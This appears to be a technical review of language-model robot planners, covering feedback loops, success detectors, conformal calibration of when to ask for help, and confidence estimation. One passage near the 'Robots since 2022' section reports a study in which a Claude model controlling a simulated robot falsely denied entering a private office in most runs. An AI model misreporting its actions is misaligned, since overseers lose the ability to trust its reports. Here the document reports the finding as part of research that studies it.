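The planner repeats the failed step because the prompt contains the word "False". It adds a last step because a previously hidden white block is now in view. The Socratic Models robot, which listed the objects once, would have missed both the failure and the block.

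Feedback can also change the plan. In one demonstration, the task was to put any two blocks in a purple bowl, and the researchers had made the purple block too heavy to lift. After the grasp failed and a person typed that the block was too heavy, the planner proposed finding a lighter one.

### Tabletop runs with deliberate noise

Huang and colleagues first compared the types of feedback on a simulated table with blocks and bowls, adding random errors to the images and the arm's movements. They used eight tasks with 50 episodes each. One version, which they describe as similar to the Socratic Models demonstration, received only the list of objects at the start. It succeeded 38 percent of the time, averaged over the eight tasks. The average was 43 percent with success feedback and 51 percent with scene feedback.

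Results varied widely between the tasks behind those averages. Scene feedback raised the success rate for putting blocks in matching bowls from 56 to 82 percent, but the success rate for putting all the blocks on one side of the table was 30 percent with or without it. Detection errors can't explain the failures, because the list of objects and the feedback came from the simulator's exact record.

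The physical version used an arm with a suction gripper and a wrist-mounted camera. The MDETR detector identified the objects, and a simple rule determined success by whether the object was close enough to its target. Each task was run ten times in each condition.

| Feedback after each step | Finish a stack of three blocks | Sort fruit from bottles | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; objects listed once at the start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
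| Objects | 40% | 50% | 45% |
| Success | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Objects and success | 100% | 80% | 90% |

In the stacking task, two of the three blocks started out stacked, so the camera couldn't see the lower one. Huang and colleagues estimate that a planner with no later view of the scene has a 50 percent chance of finishing the stack. If the noisy arm also completed the necessary moves only 40 percent of the time, the overall success rate would be 20 percent, which matches the first row. Object feedback removes the hidden-block problem, leaving a 40 percent success rate. Success feedback removes most of the arm's problem, leaving up to 50 percent. Using both brings the rate close to 100 percent. This calculation relies on only ten runs per cell, but it explains why either kind of feedback alone helped so little.

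The 20 percent baseline is partly a product of the design. The arm usually performed well, so Huang and colleagues added random errors to its movements to test recovery. The main text gives a typical error of 4 millimetres, but the appendix gives 15 millimetres for stacking and 7 for sorting, a big difference when the blocks are 40 millimetres wide. The rise from 20 to 90 percent therefore measures how well feedback corrects errors of a chosen size, and it would be smaller with a more accurate arm.

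### Kitchen runs with deliberate disturbances

For the kitchen trials, Huang and colleagues added feedback to SayCan and kept its affordance scores. They ran 120 evaluations on eight instructions. In some runs, people deliberately made a skill fail, so the robot had to retry it or choose another one.

| Tasks | SayCan | With success feedback | With success and object feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking things up | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
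| Driving and picking up | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Picking things up, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Driving and picking up, disturbed | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Feedback helped most when people interfered, because SayCan can repeat a failed step only if its scores happen to rank that step highest again. Feedback also helped somewhat without interference, since skills can fail on their own.

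SayCan succeeded on 83.3 percent of undisturbed drawer tasks in Inner Monologue's trials, but on 33 percent in its own earlier drawer test. Inner Monologue's instructions were "leave the top drawer open" and "put a coke in the top drawer", while the earlier test included restocking two drinks. Success rates depend a lot on which requests the researchers chose, so comparisons are safest within one table.

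### What the feedback could not repair

A success detector can report a failure that didn't happen, which makes the robot waste time on a retry, or miss a real failure, in which case the planner continues as if the step had worked. In the kitchen prompts, a failed step gets the note "[success: no]" and a successful one usually gets no note, so a missed failure looks the same in the prompt as a success.

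A success detector's reports of success are less reliable for skills that fail often, which are the skills that most need feedback. Suppose a detector recognises 95 percent of successes but reports 20 percent of failures as successes. For a skill that works 80 percent of the time, 5 percent of the reported successes are really failures. For a skill that works a third of the time, like the drawer skills in SayCan's test, the figure is 30 percent.

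In the kitchen, one network compared the first and last images of an attempt and computed the probability that the skill had worked. If this probability passed a threshold, a second network checked whether the skill was the best match for the change between the images. The planner received only the verdict of success or failure, so it lost the same kind of information as in the mug calculation. Huang and colleagues suggest that future work describe the feedback's uncertainty in the text.

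In some runs, the planner ignored correct feedback and proposed skills for objects that weren't in the scene. Huang and colleagues also report that feedback reduced planning failures but introduced new kinds of failure.

The kitchen trials provide little evidence about perception because people supplied the object lists. A person looked at the robot's camera view and typed something like "[scene: coke can, apple]". Huang and colleagues tested two detectors on ten kitchen episodes to see whether software could replace the person. ViLD, the detector in Socratic Models, found 72.0 percent of the objects, and 85.7 percent of its reports were right. MDETR found 87.5 percent, but only 39.6 percent of its reports were right. If ViLD's misses were independent, it would list every object on a counter with three objects about 37 percent of the time. The 11.7-point gain from adding object feedback in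 the kitchen therefore reflects near-perfect object recognition, and the trials can't show how much of that gain would remain with a detector.

Repeated attempts can't make up for a skill the robot lacks. Huang and colleagues write that the low-level policies limit the whole system no matter how well the language model reasons. They also let the planner ask a person questions, such as which drink they would prefer, but only as a demonstration. The system did not estimate when a question was worth asking.

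### What small samples and human raters can show

The 101 instructions are enough to support SayCan's main claims. If they were a random sample, 85 correct plans would put the true rate between about 76 and 90 percent, and the gap between 67 and 84 percent would be too large to be due to chance. But the researchers wrote or selected the instructions to test particular abilities, so the 84 percent doesn't estimate how often SayCan would plan correctly for a family at home. Differences between types of instruction are much less certain, since in a group of 15 instructions a single result changes the rate by almost 7 points.

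Inner Monologue's main gains are also unlikely to be due to chance. On the tabletop, the rise from 4 successes in 20 runs to 18 in 20 is far larger than chance would explain, though 10 out of 10 for stacking is compatible with a true rate as low as 69 percent. In the kitchen, if the 120 evaluations were split evenly among the three systems, the difference between 30.8 and 60.4 percent is probably real, but the increases from 30.8 to 48.7 and from 48.7 to 60.4 could each be due to chance.

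Individual rows of the kitchen results table are even weaker evidence, since percentages like 12.5, 44.4 and 83.3 suggest eight, nine and six runs. Zero successes in nine runs would be consistent with a true success rate of up to a third, so "near zero under disturbances" describes these runs better than it predicts how SayCan would do in others.

Human judges suit this task because a request like "bring me something to eat" has many correct answers, which no fixed final state would cover. Taking two votes out of three also protects against careless mistakes. If each judge is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. But a majority can't correct a mistake that all the judges share, and judges can report only what they are asked about. For SayCan's execution score, they were asked whether the robot achieved the task, so a robot that knocked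 over a bottle while delivering an apple could still pass. By contrast, people who labelled episodes for training the skills could mark collisions as unsafe.

### Robots since 2022

The first improvement was to the robot's skills. *RT-1* (2022), by many of the same researchers, describes a policy trained on about 130,000 demonstrations. The team ran it inside SayCan on 15 long instructions in two real kitchens and compared it with two earlier types of policy trained on the same data. The original SayCan had planned 73 percent of such instructions correctly and completed 47 percent. With a slightly different prompt, the planner got 87 percent right with all three policies.

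| Policy inside SayCan | Plan right | Task done, first kitchen | Task done, second kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 87% | 33% | 0% |
| BC-Z, the design that SayCan had used | 87% | 53% | 13% |
| RT-1 | 87% | 67% | 67% |

Completion rates ranged from 0 to 67 percent at the same planning score. The robot's training area was modeled on the first kitchen but not the second, so the trials also tested the robot in unfamiliar surroundings, which the original SayCan trial barely did.

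Robots have since been tested in places much less like their training rooms. In September 2026, the humanoid robot company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that the robots had never been in, with tasks such as tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The robots completed the whole task in 237 of 420 trials (56 percent), according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese technology report. A version without the company's dataset of human behaviour managed 9 percent, as Salvador reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026). SayCan's rate in the real kitchen was slightly higher, at 60 percent, but that kitchen closely resembled its training room, and its tasks mostly involved carrying snacks and drinks.

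The division into a planner and a set of skills is still used, often with text passing between them. In Google's Gemini Robotics system, a planning model gives the action model natural-language instructions for each step and estimates its own success and progress, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) reports that a newer version of the planning model detects success more accurately. In *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each skill outputs its progress as it runs, so the planner can step in at particular events instead of checking constantly. On three tasks with a physical arm, this system succeeded 58.3 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for a single policy with the same data and computing power.

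The closest descendant of SayCan is probably *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT Astra, a vision-language model from OpenAI, directs a humanoid robot by calling skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. *HomeBody* adds a lasting memory of where objects are and a report of each skill's outcome, both of which SayCan lacked. In a kitchen it had never seen, the robot sorted out cartons that had gone bad and fetched medicine that was out of view at the start. These are demonstrations, like the Socratic Models rollouts, and don't give a success rate.

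Simulated trials show current limits more clearly. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a competition whose tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. On 14 tasks that were hard for the team's trained policy, GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot directly and met an average of 0.639 of the goal conditions, against 0.108 for the policy. The team mostly chose tasks on which Astra had already done better in its earlier tests, which inflates the gap. Astra received the result of every movement, including whether the movement had stalled. In an earlier version, Astra sent short sequences of actions without feedback and couldn't tell what had happened. The team reports that changes to the tools Astra used to control the robot mattered more than the wording of the prompts.

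Larchenko and colleagues also tried something close to Inner Monologue. One language model watched the robot's cameras and described how to recover when the trained policy got stuck, and Astra carried out the recovery and returned control to the policy. They found no gain that they could attribute to the interventions. On two tasks that required attaching parts precisely, the combined system scored zero in all eight attempts, just like the policy alone, because control went back to a policy that couldn't do the step. Huang and colleagues had described this limit in 2022, and the much stronger language models didn't remove it.

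Whole tasks are still much harder than their parts. The competition entry completed 27.3 percent of its tasks in full. On another household benchmark, the best models reached 59 percent of the individual goals but finished 16 percent of the tasks (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, *When Robots Do the Chores*, 2026).

Newer models can also give people false reports. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), five Claude models controlled a simulated robot in situations meant to provoke failures. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied that the robot had entered a private office, although the model knew or suspected that it had. The false reports in Inner Monologue came from a separate detector, so a better detector could reduce them, but it would not help when the planner itself misreports what happened.

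SayCan had no option to decline or ask, but developers now measure these abilities. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* announced a benchmark for models that direct robots, testing them on judging whether a step is physically feasible and on asking a person for clarification.

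## Experiments that calibrate the planner and let the robot ask for help

A robot that can ask for help needs a rule for when to ask. Asking before every step saves the person little work, but a robot that never asks may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A fixed rule such as "ask when confidence is below 80 percent" works only if the language model's confidence is calibrated. KnowNo, a planner by Ren and colleagues, avoids this requirement by setting its cut-off with conformal prediction. This statistical method uses cases in which people have already marked the right answer to build sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability.

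### From five scores to a question

KnowNo gives the language model a text prompt with the visible objects, the instruction and some worked examples. The model writes four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five, and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. The probabilities of the letters A to E become the scores. Every answer is one letter long, so a wordy description no longer lowers a step's score. Synonyms also split the probability less, because the prompt asks for options with different meanings.

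Ren and colleagues also tried calibrating on the probabilities of whole sentences instead of the letters of multiple-choice options. In the simulated setting where the options differed most in length, this raised the share of cases in which the robot asked for help from 79 to 100 percent. In the setting where lengths differed least, the share rose from 18 to 32 percent. Correcting the sentence scores for length didn't help, so besides removing the effect of length, the multiple-choice format may also make the model's confidence more accurate.

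Calibration starts from $N$ example situations. For each situation $x_i$ with right option $y_i$, the program looks up the score $\hat f$ that the model gave to the right option, and then computes

$$\kappa_i = 1 - \hat{f}(x_i)_{y_i}, \qquad \hat{q} = \text{the } \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil\text{-th smallest } \kappa_i, \qquad C(x) = \{\, y : \hat{f}(x)_y \ge 1 - \hat{q} \,\}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error level that the user accepts, and $C(x)$ is the set of options that remain in a new situation. With 400 cases and an error level of 15 percent, 401 × 0.85 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st smallest value of $\kappa$ is 0.80, KnowNo keeps every option that scores at least 0.20. Suppose someone says "fetch me the mug" and the model gives the white mug 0.55, the blue mug 0.30 and a measuring cup 0.10. Both mugs remain, so the robot asks which one. If the white mug scored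 0.85 and the blue one 0.10, the robot would fetch the white one without asking.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its $\kappa$ is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ordering. The chance that it falls in the first 341 places is 341/401, or 85 percent, and in those cases the right option stays in the set. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. A poor model gives the right option low scores, so the cut-off drops, more options remain, and the robot asks for help more often. GPT-3.5 favoured the letters D and E regardless of content, but the plans made with it were right 87 percent of the time, the same as with Google's PaLM 2. The robot would have needed help in 86 percent of cases with GPT-3.5, compared with 67 percent with PaLM 2.

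The 85 percent is an average over the calibration sets the researchers might have collected. The true rate for a particular set of 400 could be a few points lower, and for about one set in a hundred it would be 81 percent or less. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate at a stricter level, so that the target holds for 99 percent of possible calibration sets. With 400 cases, this moves the cut-off from the 341st value to about the 357th.

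### Tasks with several steps or several right answers

If each step had its own guarantee, the risk of error would build up over a task. Each action also changes what the robot sees next, so the steps can't serve as independent calibration cases. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks and gives each task the lowest score that any of its correct steps received. A task whose correct steps scored 0.90, 0.35 and 0.70 gets a score of 0.35.

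This gives one cut-off for every step. The lowest score clears the cut-off exactly when all the scores do, so an 85 percent chance that the lowest score clears it is an 85 percent chance that no step loses its right option. The robot can apply the cut-off to each step as it comes, without knowing the later ones. However, it asks more questions, because the lowest of several scores tends to be low, which lowers the cut-off and lets more options through.

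Some requests have more than one acceptable answer, such as "bring me a cola" when either Coke or Pepsi may do. In these cases, KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option that scored highest, and when the robot asks for help, the person has to choose the highest-ranked acceptable option.

One weakness of guarantees about averages is that a lucky guess can count as a success, as happened in one recorded case. The robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, but there were a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and the kitchen had a top and a middle drawer. KnowNo kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person meant. Ren and colleagues attribute the guess to the language model's bias towards top drawers.

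### Trials in simulation and on robots

The simulated trials used an arm at a table with three blocks and three bowls. The person had one exact goal in mind but described it vaguely, by attribute ("receptacle" for a bowl), number ("a few blocks") or place ("next to the green bowl"). Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with five alternatives. Simple Set adds options in order of their raw scores until the scores sum to the target. Ensemble Set does the same, but scores each option by how often the model picks it across 20 versions of the prompt. In Prompt Set, the model writes the set of possible options itself, and in Binary it writes "certain" or "uncertain". No Help always carries out the top option.

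With 200 trials per method in each setting, KnowNo came closest overall to the 85 percent success target. Simple Set and Ensemble Set didn't reach it consistently, and Prompt Set succeeded only 35 percent of the time when the instruction was vague about location. Ensemble Set did well at lower targets, but it needed 20 times the computing time. In some cases none of its 20 prompts produced the right option, so no cut-off could have included it.

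The physical trials used two robots. In 50 trials per method, an arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75 percent. A wheeled robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored and threw away objects, with a target of 85 percent. For a fair comparison, the researchers tuned Simple Set until its plans were right as often as KnowNo's.

| Test | Method | Plan right | Task done | Robot asks |
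|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | No Help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | No Help | 62% | 51% | Never |

The paper's headline result is that KnowNo reduces help by 10 to 24 percent, meaning percentage points. In both physical tests the reduction was 14 points, or a little under a fifth of the questions. The 24-point reduction comes from the most ambiguous simulated setting, at the success levels where the gap was widest. The reduction was smaller when counted by whole sorting trials: 92 percent of KnowNo's trials included at least one question, compared with all of Simple Set's.

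### What the raw scores got wrong

Simple Set, which uses uncalibrated confidence scores, needed a target of 58 percent to get 76 percent of sorting plans right. With the target set at 75 percent, it requested help at 87 percent of steps. By this measure, the raw scores were too cautious, partly because adding whole options overshoots the target. Yet a planner that simply trusted the highest score asked far too few questions and was right in only 41 percent of the sorting runs, so neither the size of a score nor its rank was a safe guide to whether the robot should act.

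Most of the planners from 2022, including SayCan, worked like No Help. The gap between 41 and 76 percent estimates how much this hurts performance when instructions leave something out. It doesn't measure how much language models get wrong, because the prompt revealed the person's taste for only 10 of the 28 foods. No planner could be sure that this person likes lemons and dislikes waffles, so the planner's mistake is to act on a guess instead of asking.

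A success rate that includes the person's help can also hide how often the robot fails when it acts alone. A robot that asks for help in 80 percent of cases, and always succeeds with it, could be wrong in three out of four of the remaining cases and still meet an 85 percent target. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) later tested KnowNo and found a less extreme version of this problem. KnowNo met its target almost exactly, at 84.5 percent, but when it was certain, its choice was wrong or overconfident 35.3 percent of the time.

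### Four premises behind the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the calibration cases. Ren and colleagues drew both from the same lists of objects and request templates, so their trials can't show what happens elsewhere. For example, if the planner keeps the right option in 90 percent of clear requests and 65 percent of vague ones, the average is 85 percent when a fifth of the calibration requests are vague. In a household where half of them are vague, it drops to 77.5 percent, and the robot gets no warning. Recalibrating is practical once somebody notices that the old calibration no longer fits, since labelling 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for longer tasks.

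The text description of the scene must also be accurate, and Ren and colleagues name this requirement as part of their main limitation. Their detector had trouble telling the toy peanut butter from the meat patty, so they changed the trials to keep the two apart. If a detector lists a sugar bowl as the only mug, "pick up the mug" scores high, only one option remains, and the robot doesn't ask for help. Calibration could account for such errors if people labelled the calibration cases by what was really on the table, but the robot would then ask for help more often.

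Restaurant trials show how common these unnoticed errors can be. In a simulated restaurant, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, had a robot take and serve orders. It delivered the right items in 21 of 38 attempts, and it failed mainly because it misheard the order or mistook another object for the one the customer wanted. It had no reason to ask, because from its point of view nothing was unclear. The researchers then gave customers a stop button, which made the language model work out what had gone wrong and plan again. Success rose to 43 of 50, and the button rescued 8 of those. The other 35 successes are 70 percent of the attempts, already well above the earlier 55 percent, so the button explains only about half of the gain. (The two trials also had different customers.)

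Asking for help works only if the person answers correctly. The kitchen robot asked in 67 percent of tasks, so if one answer in 20 were wrong, its success rate would drop by up to 3 percentage points. The sorting robot asked about 1.7 questions per trial, and the same error rate would lower its success rate by about 6 percentage points. People also miss mistakes when the robot doesn't ask them anything. Terashima and colleagues report that some customers at an event didn't notice the robot's mistakes, although they were watching it closely.

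Finally, the low-level controller has to do what the plan requires. It failed only once in KnowNo's 50 food-sorting trials, but the researchers had put clear tape on the donut, the waffle and some other items so that the suction gripper could hold them. In the kitchen, skills worked about 86 percent of the time and plans were right 87 percent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 75 percent, close to the 76 percent of tasks that the robot completed. A user who asked for 85 percent success would therefore get less than that.

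### Introspective planning

KnowNo asks for help too often partly because the model scores the options without reasoning about them first. Introspective planning has the model write down its reasoning before it chooses. People first mark the valid options for a set of training tasks, and the model then explains why those options are valid. For a new request, the program finds the three training tasks with the most similar wording and puts their explanations in the prompt as examples. Two rival methods, which had the model write its explanations without being given the right answers, barely improved on simpler prompts because some of the explanations were misleading.

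Liang, Zhang and Fisac tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen requests, many of them about safety, such as which bowl can go in the microwave. They introduced new measures because a help rate alone can mislead. A robot should ask when a request is vague and ask about the right things. Under the old measures, a robot that is asked for a soda succeeds even if it responds "Coke, Sprite or apple?", which includes an option that isn't a soda.

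| Method | Wanted option in the set | Robot asks | Set exactly right | Asks although the task is clear | Wrong or overconfident when certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| The model writes the set itself | 82.5% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Introspective planning with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 58.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, direct answer | 96.5% | 67.5% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

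The explanations cut needless questions from half of the clear tasks to about one in sixteen. But the best method, asking the model directly for the set of valid options, had no guarantee. It beat the conformal version on every measure in the table except the number of questions. It asked more questions, but never about a clear task. Letting the model write the set itself was the worst method in KnowNo's simulated tests with PaLM 2, but with GPT-4 Turbo it came close to KnowNo's success rate with far fewer needless questions.

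Conformal prediction probably does worse because of how it treats requests with several valid answers. Suppose a person asks for "a soda" and the model gives Coke a probability of 0.80 and Sprite 0.12. To cover the people who wanted Sprite, the cut-off has to drop to about 0.12, which keeps an irrelevant option with a probability of 0.15 in the set for some other request. Liang, Zhang and Fisac point out that their method treats the options as mutually exclusive. They tried a version that allows several right answers, but its sets were too large to be useful.

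Introspective planning keeps all four of KnowNo's premises, and its benefit also depends on training tasks that resemble the new ones. About 100 labeled examples were enough for satisfactory results. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead retrains the planner's language model to produce smaller conformal sets, which also substantially reduced the number of questions in an environment the robot already knew.

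### Planning for a team of robots

The first obstacle to planning for several robots is the number of options. A single planner choosing for 15 robots with 28 possible actions each faces about 5 × 10²¹ combinations. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) have the robots choose in turn. Each robot's language model scores that robot's 28 actions, given what the others have already chosen, so a team of 15 needs 420 scores per step. The calibration works like KnowNo's for several steps, except that the sequence covers every robot at every step. The lowest score in the sequence is again used as the score for the whole mission.

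On 110 simulated household missions with 1 to 15 robots, plans from GPT-3.5 were right 94.6 percent of the time for a target of 90 percent, and 96.6 percent for a target of 95. Robots needed help with 4.4 and 8.1 percent of their decisions, respectively. They needed more help with weaker models. At the 90 percent target, the help rate was 8.9 percent with Llama 3 8B and 25 percent with Llama 2 7B. These rates count single decisions, so they are not directly comparable to KnowNo's, which look much higher. If three robots make ten decisions each and the requests are independent, a rate of 4.4 percent means the robots ask at least one question in about three out of four missions.

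A planner that chose actions for two robots at once asked for help far more often than one that had the robots take turns. With Llama 2 and a target of 80 percent, it needed help 62 percent of the time instead of 16 percent, and took 23 minutes instead of 3 to write a plan. Letting the model propose just four joint actions, as KnowNo does, failed with larger teams because the four often included no valid action. At least one was valid in 95 percent of steps with one robot, but in only 20 percent with ten.

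An uncertain robot can also ask its teammates for help before asking a person. It proposes a new order of turns, and all the robots choose again. In one mission, a water bottle was in a closed fridge, and the first robot couldn't decide between going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When another robot went first, the fridge was the only option left. This worked in two of the five missions that Wang, He and Kantaros tried. They argue that the guarantee still holds because the calibration sequences can contain changing orders. However, repeating the choice until one option remains favours orders in which the model is confident, including those in which it is wrong. The tests of mission success also did not use this feature.

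The extension to teams keeps all of KnowNo's premises. It assumes that the objects and their locations are known and don't move, that skills never fail, that users answer faithfully, and that new missions resemble old ones. The success rates above are for plans, so they don't measure how often real robots would complete their missions.

### CURE's separate estimates

KnowNo reacts in the same way to a vague request, an unfamiliar task and a plan that is likely to fail. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate the three separately in a system called CURE. Vagueness and unfamiliarity together make up epistemic uncertainty, the kind that better information could reduce. The chance that a sensible plan still fails is intrinsic uncertainty. CURE combines them in one number:

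$$U = 1 - \alpha_1\,(1 - \alpha_2 A_{\text{amb}})\,p + \alpha_3 A_{\text{sim}}$$

Here $A_{\text{amb}}$ is 0 for a clear request and 1 for a vague one, $p$ is the expected success rate, and $A_{\text{sim}}$ grows as the task becomes less familiar. The researchers set the weights to 1, 0.6 and 30. For a clear, familiar task with $p = 0.9$, the uncertainty is 0.10. It rises to 0.64 if the request is vague, or to 0.40 if the request is clear but $A_{\text{sim}}$ is 0.01.

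A small network, trained on tasks with known outcomes, estimates $p$ and the vagueness from a language model's internal activations. Familiarity is measured with random network distillation, a method first used to reward reinforcement-learning agents for exploring. One network has random, fixed weights, and a second network learns to copy its output on known tasks. The copy is accurate on new tasks that resemble the known ones and poor on unfamiliar ones, and the size of the mismatch gives $A_{\text{sim}}$.

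Yin and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how well each method's estimates ordered tasks by actual success, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. CURE scored 0.454 on the kitchen tasks and 0.635 on the tabletop tasks, compared with 0.336 and 0.302 for KnowNo. The familiarity term contributed little, since CURE still scored 0.417 and 0.610 without it. In the kitchen, just asking the language model whether the request was vague achieved 0.433, so most of CURE's advantage there came from spotting vague requests.

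The comparison puts KnowNo at a greater disadvantage than it appears to. KnowNo outputs a set of options, so the researchers used the raw probability of its best option and left out the conformal step. CURE therefore beat an uncalibrated score, and CURE had also been trained on the outcomes of similar tasks.

CURE also lacks the guarantee. Yin and colleagues state that its uncertainty scores aren't calibrated to success rates, so a score of 0.30 doesn't mean a 30 percent chance of failure, and the formula allows scores above 1. A person can use the scores to pick the ten tasks out of a hundred that most need checking, but not to estimate how often the other ninety will succeed. CURE replaces KnowNo's assumption that the controller always works with a learned estimate of success, which is only as good as its training tasks. The researchers say each new set of tasks needs its own training.

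### Act, ask or learn

When KnowNo is uncertain, it can only ask a question, which doesn't help when the person's wish is clear but the arm can't carry it out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, February 2026) lets the robot choose between acting, asking and requesting a lesson. The planner chooses among options that come from the controller itself, so it can't propose something the arm never does.

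The controller proposes ten possible movements. For each one, a network called a world model predicts the resulting camera images, and Gemini describes the predicted result in a sentence. The program merges descriptions that mean the same thing and adds "none of the above". A vision-language model then scores the options, and conformal prediction determines which remain. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a question and scores them again using the answer. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the arm, and a small added network learns from the correction.

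The scores needed work before calibration, because the model was often overconfident. In one case, the person asks for the block to go into the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model strongly favours the right-hand hole. Yuan and colleagues instead have it list what the person might mean, and then combine the answers:

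$$P(y \mid \text{descriptions}, \text{instruction}) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \text{descriptions}, \theta)\; P(\theta \mid \text{instruction})$$

Each $\theta$ is a possible intention. If the model assigns probability 0.9 to the person being right-handed, the right-hand hole gets about 0.9 and "none of the above" gets about 0.1, since no movement suits a left-handed person. If the cut-off is low enough, both options remain and the robot asks for help. Across the three tasks in the study, this scoring with conformal prediction gave the best balance between covering the correct options and avoiding needless questions. Prompting the model to reason step by step made it classify almost every case as ambiguous.

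The results for putting a cup into one of two bins come from 20 clear and 20 vague instructions.

| System | Success, clear instructions | Success, vague instructions | Wrong action, vague instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 | Not reported |
| Uncalibrated choice among movements | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Calibrated, with questions | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
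| Calibrated, with questions and retraining | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The uncalibrated version acted wrongly on 8 of the 20 vague instructions, the same failure as a 2022 planner's. With calibration, the robot recognised five vague cases in which it needed a person to step in. After retraining, it no longer asked for this help. It succeeded more often but acted wrongly twice as often. With 20 trials, a difference of two could easily be chance. The calibration set had only 80 cases, so the true coverage could easily be 4 points away from the 85 percent target. In the other two tasks, which need more precise contact, the final system fell somewhat short of the target.

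Retraining took less of people's time than the alternatives. In the cup task, a person controlled the arm for about 6 percent of the time. That share was 10 percent when the person decided when to step in, and 16 percent when disagreement between copies of the controller triggered the request. However, the comparison counts a spoken question as a single time step, which favours the method in which the robot asks questions.

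This design no longer assumes that the controller can carry out any plan. Instead, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes that the imagined outcomes match what will happen and that their descriptions are correct and complete. KnowNo needed a correct description of the table's current state, while this system needs one of its future state, and a model that reads images has to supply both descriptions.

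## Experiments that measure confidence in what the robot sees

Robots that ask for help still rely on a model to interpret the camera image. That model can match the instruction to the wrong object or wrongly classify whether a step worked, and relevant parts of the scene may be out of view. Recent experiments give reasons to doubt that the model's own confidence is a good guide to how far the planner should rely on its output, although it is the easiest guide to use.

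### Why a model's own confidence shares its mistakes

*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a robot matches a phrase like "the hairspray" to an object in an image when the vision-language model doesn't expose its probabilities. A user could ask the model how sure it is, or show it several altered copies of the image and check whether its answers agree. But both methods rely on the same network that produced the answer. If its training left it unable to tell disinfectant from hairspray, that confusion affects the confidence estimate as well as the answer, and repeating the question won't remove it.

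A planner that uses a model's stated confidence as evidence about the scene also assumes that this confidence depends on what the model saw. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* by replacing a model's description of an image with a different one and checking whether its stated confidence changed. The confidence barely changed in about 40 percent of cases with Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, and in 82 to 90 percent with a version that other researchers had trained to be better calibrated. Hiding all of the model's reasoning raised its confidence. The models were small and the questions were mostly mathematical ones about pictures, so the figures may not carry over to a robot.

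### Counting similar past cases

Zhang and colleagues estimate confidence from a record of the model's past answers. Each entry holds an image, an instruction, one object, the model's answer about whether the object fits, and the correct answer. For a new object, the program gives each entry a weight according to its similarity:

$$w_j = e^{-10\,(d_{\text{text}} + d_{\text{cross}} + d_{\text{image}})}$$

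The three distances measure differences in the instructions, in how well the words match the picture, and in the pictures themselves. An entry with all three distances at 0.02 counts as 0.55 of a case, and one with all three at 0.1 counts as 0.05.

Suppose the model answers that a can matches "hairspray", and the similar entries have these total weights (the numbers are invented):

| | Model answered "match" | Model answered "no match" | Total |
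|---|---|---|---|
| Object did match | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Object did not match | 3 | 5 | 8 |

A Beta distribution describes what the program believes about an unknown rate, and updating it on yes-or-no (Bernoulli) outcomes only requires adding to two counts. The counts start at small values that sum to 1, here 0.5 each. The estimated share of objects that match is then 4.5/13, or 0.35. The model answers "match" for an estimated 4.5/5 (0.90) of real matches and 3.5/9 (0.39) of the others. Bayes' rule combines the three:

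$$P(\text{match} \mid \text{"match"}) = \frac{0.35 \times 0.90}{0.35 \times 0.90 + 0.65 \times 0.39} \approx 0.55$$

The model might report 95 percent confidence in this can, but its record on similar cans supports 55 percent.

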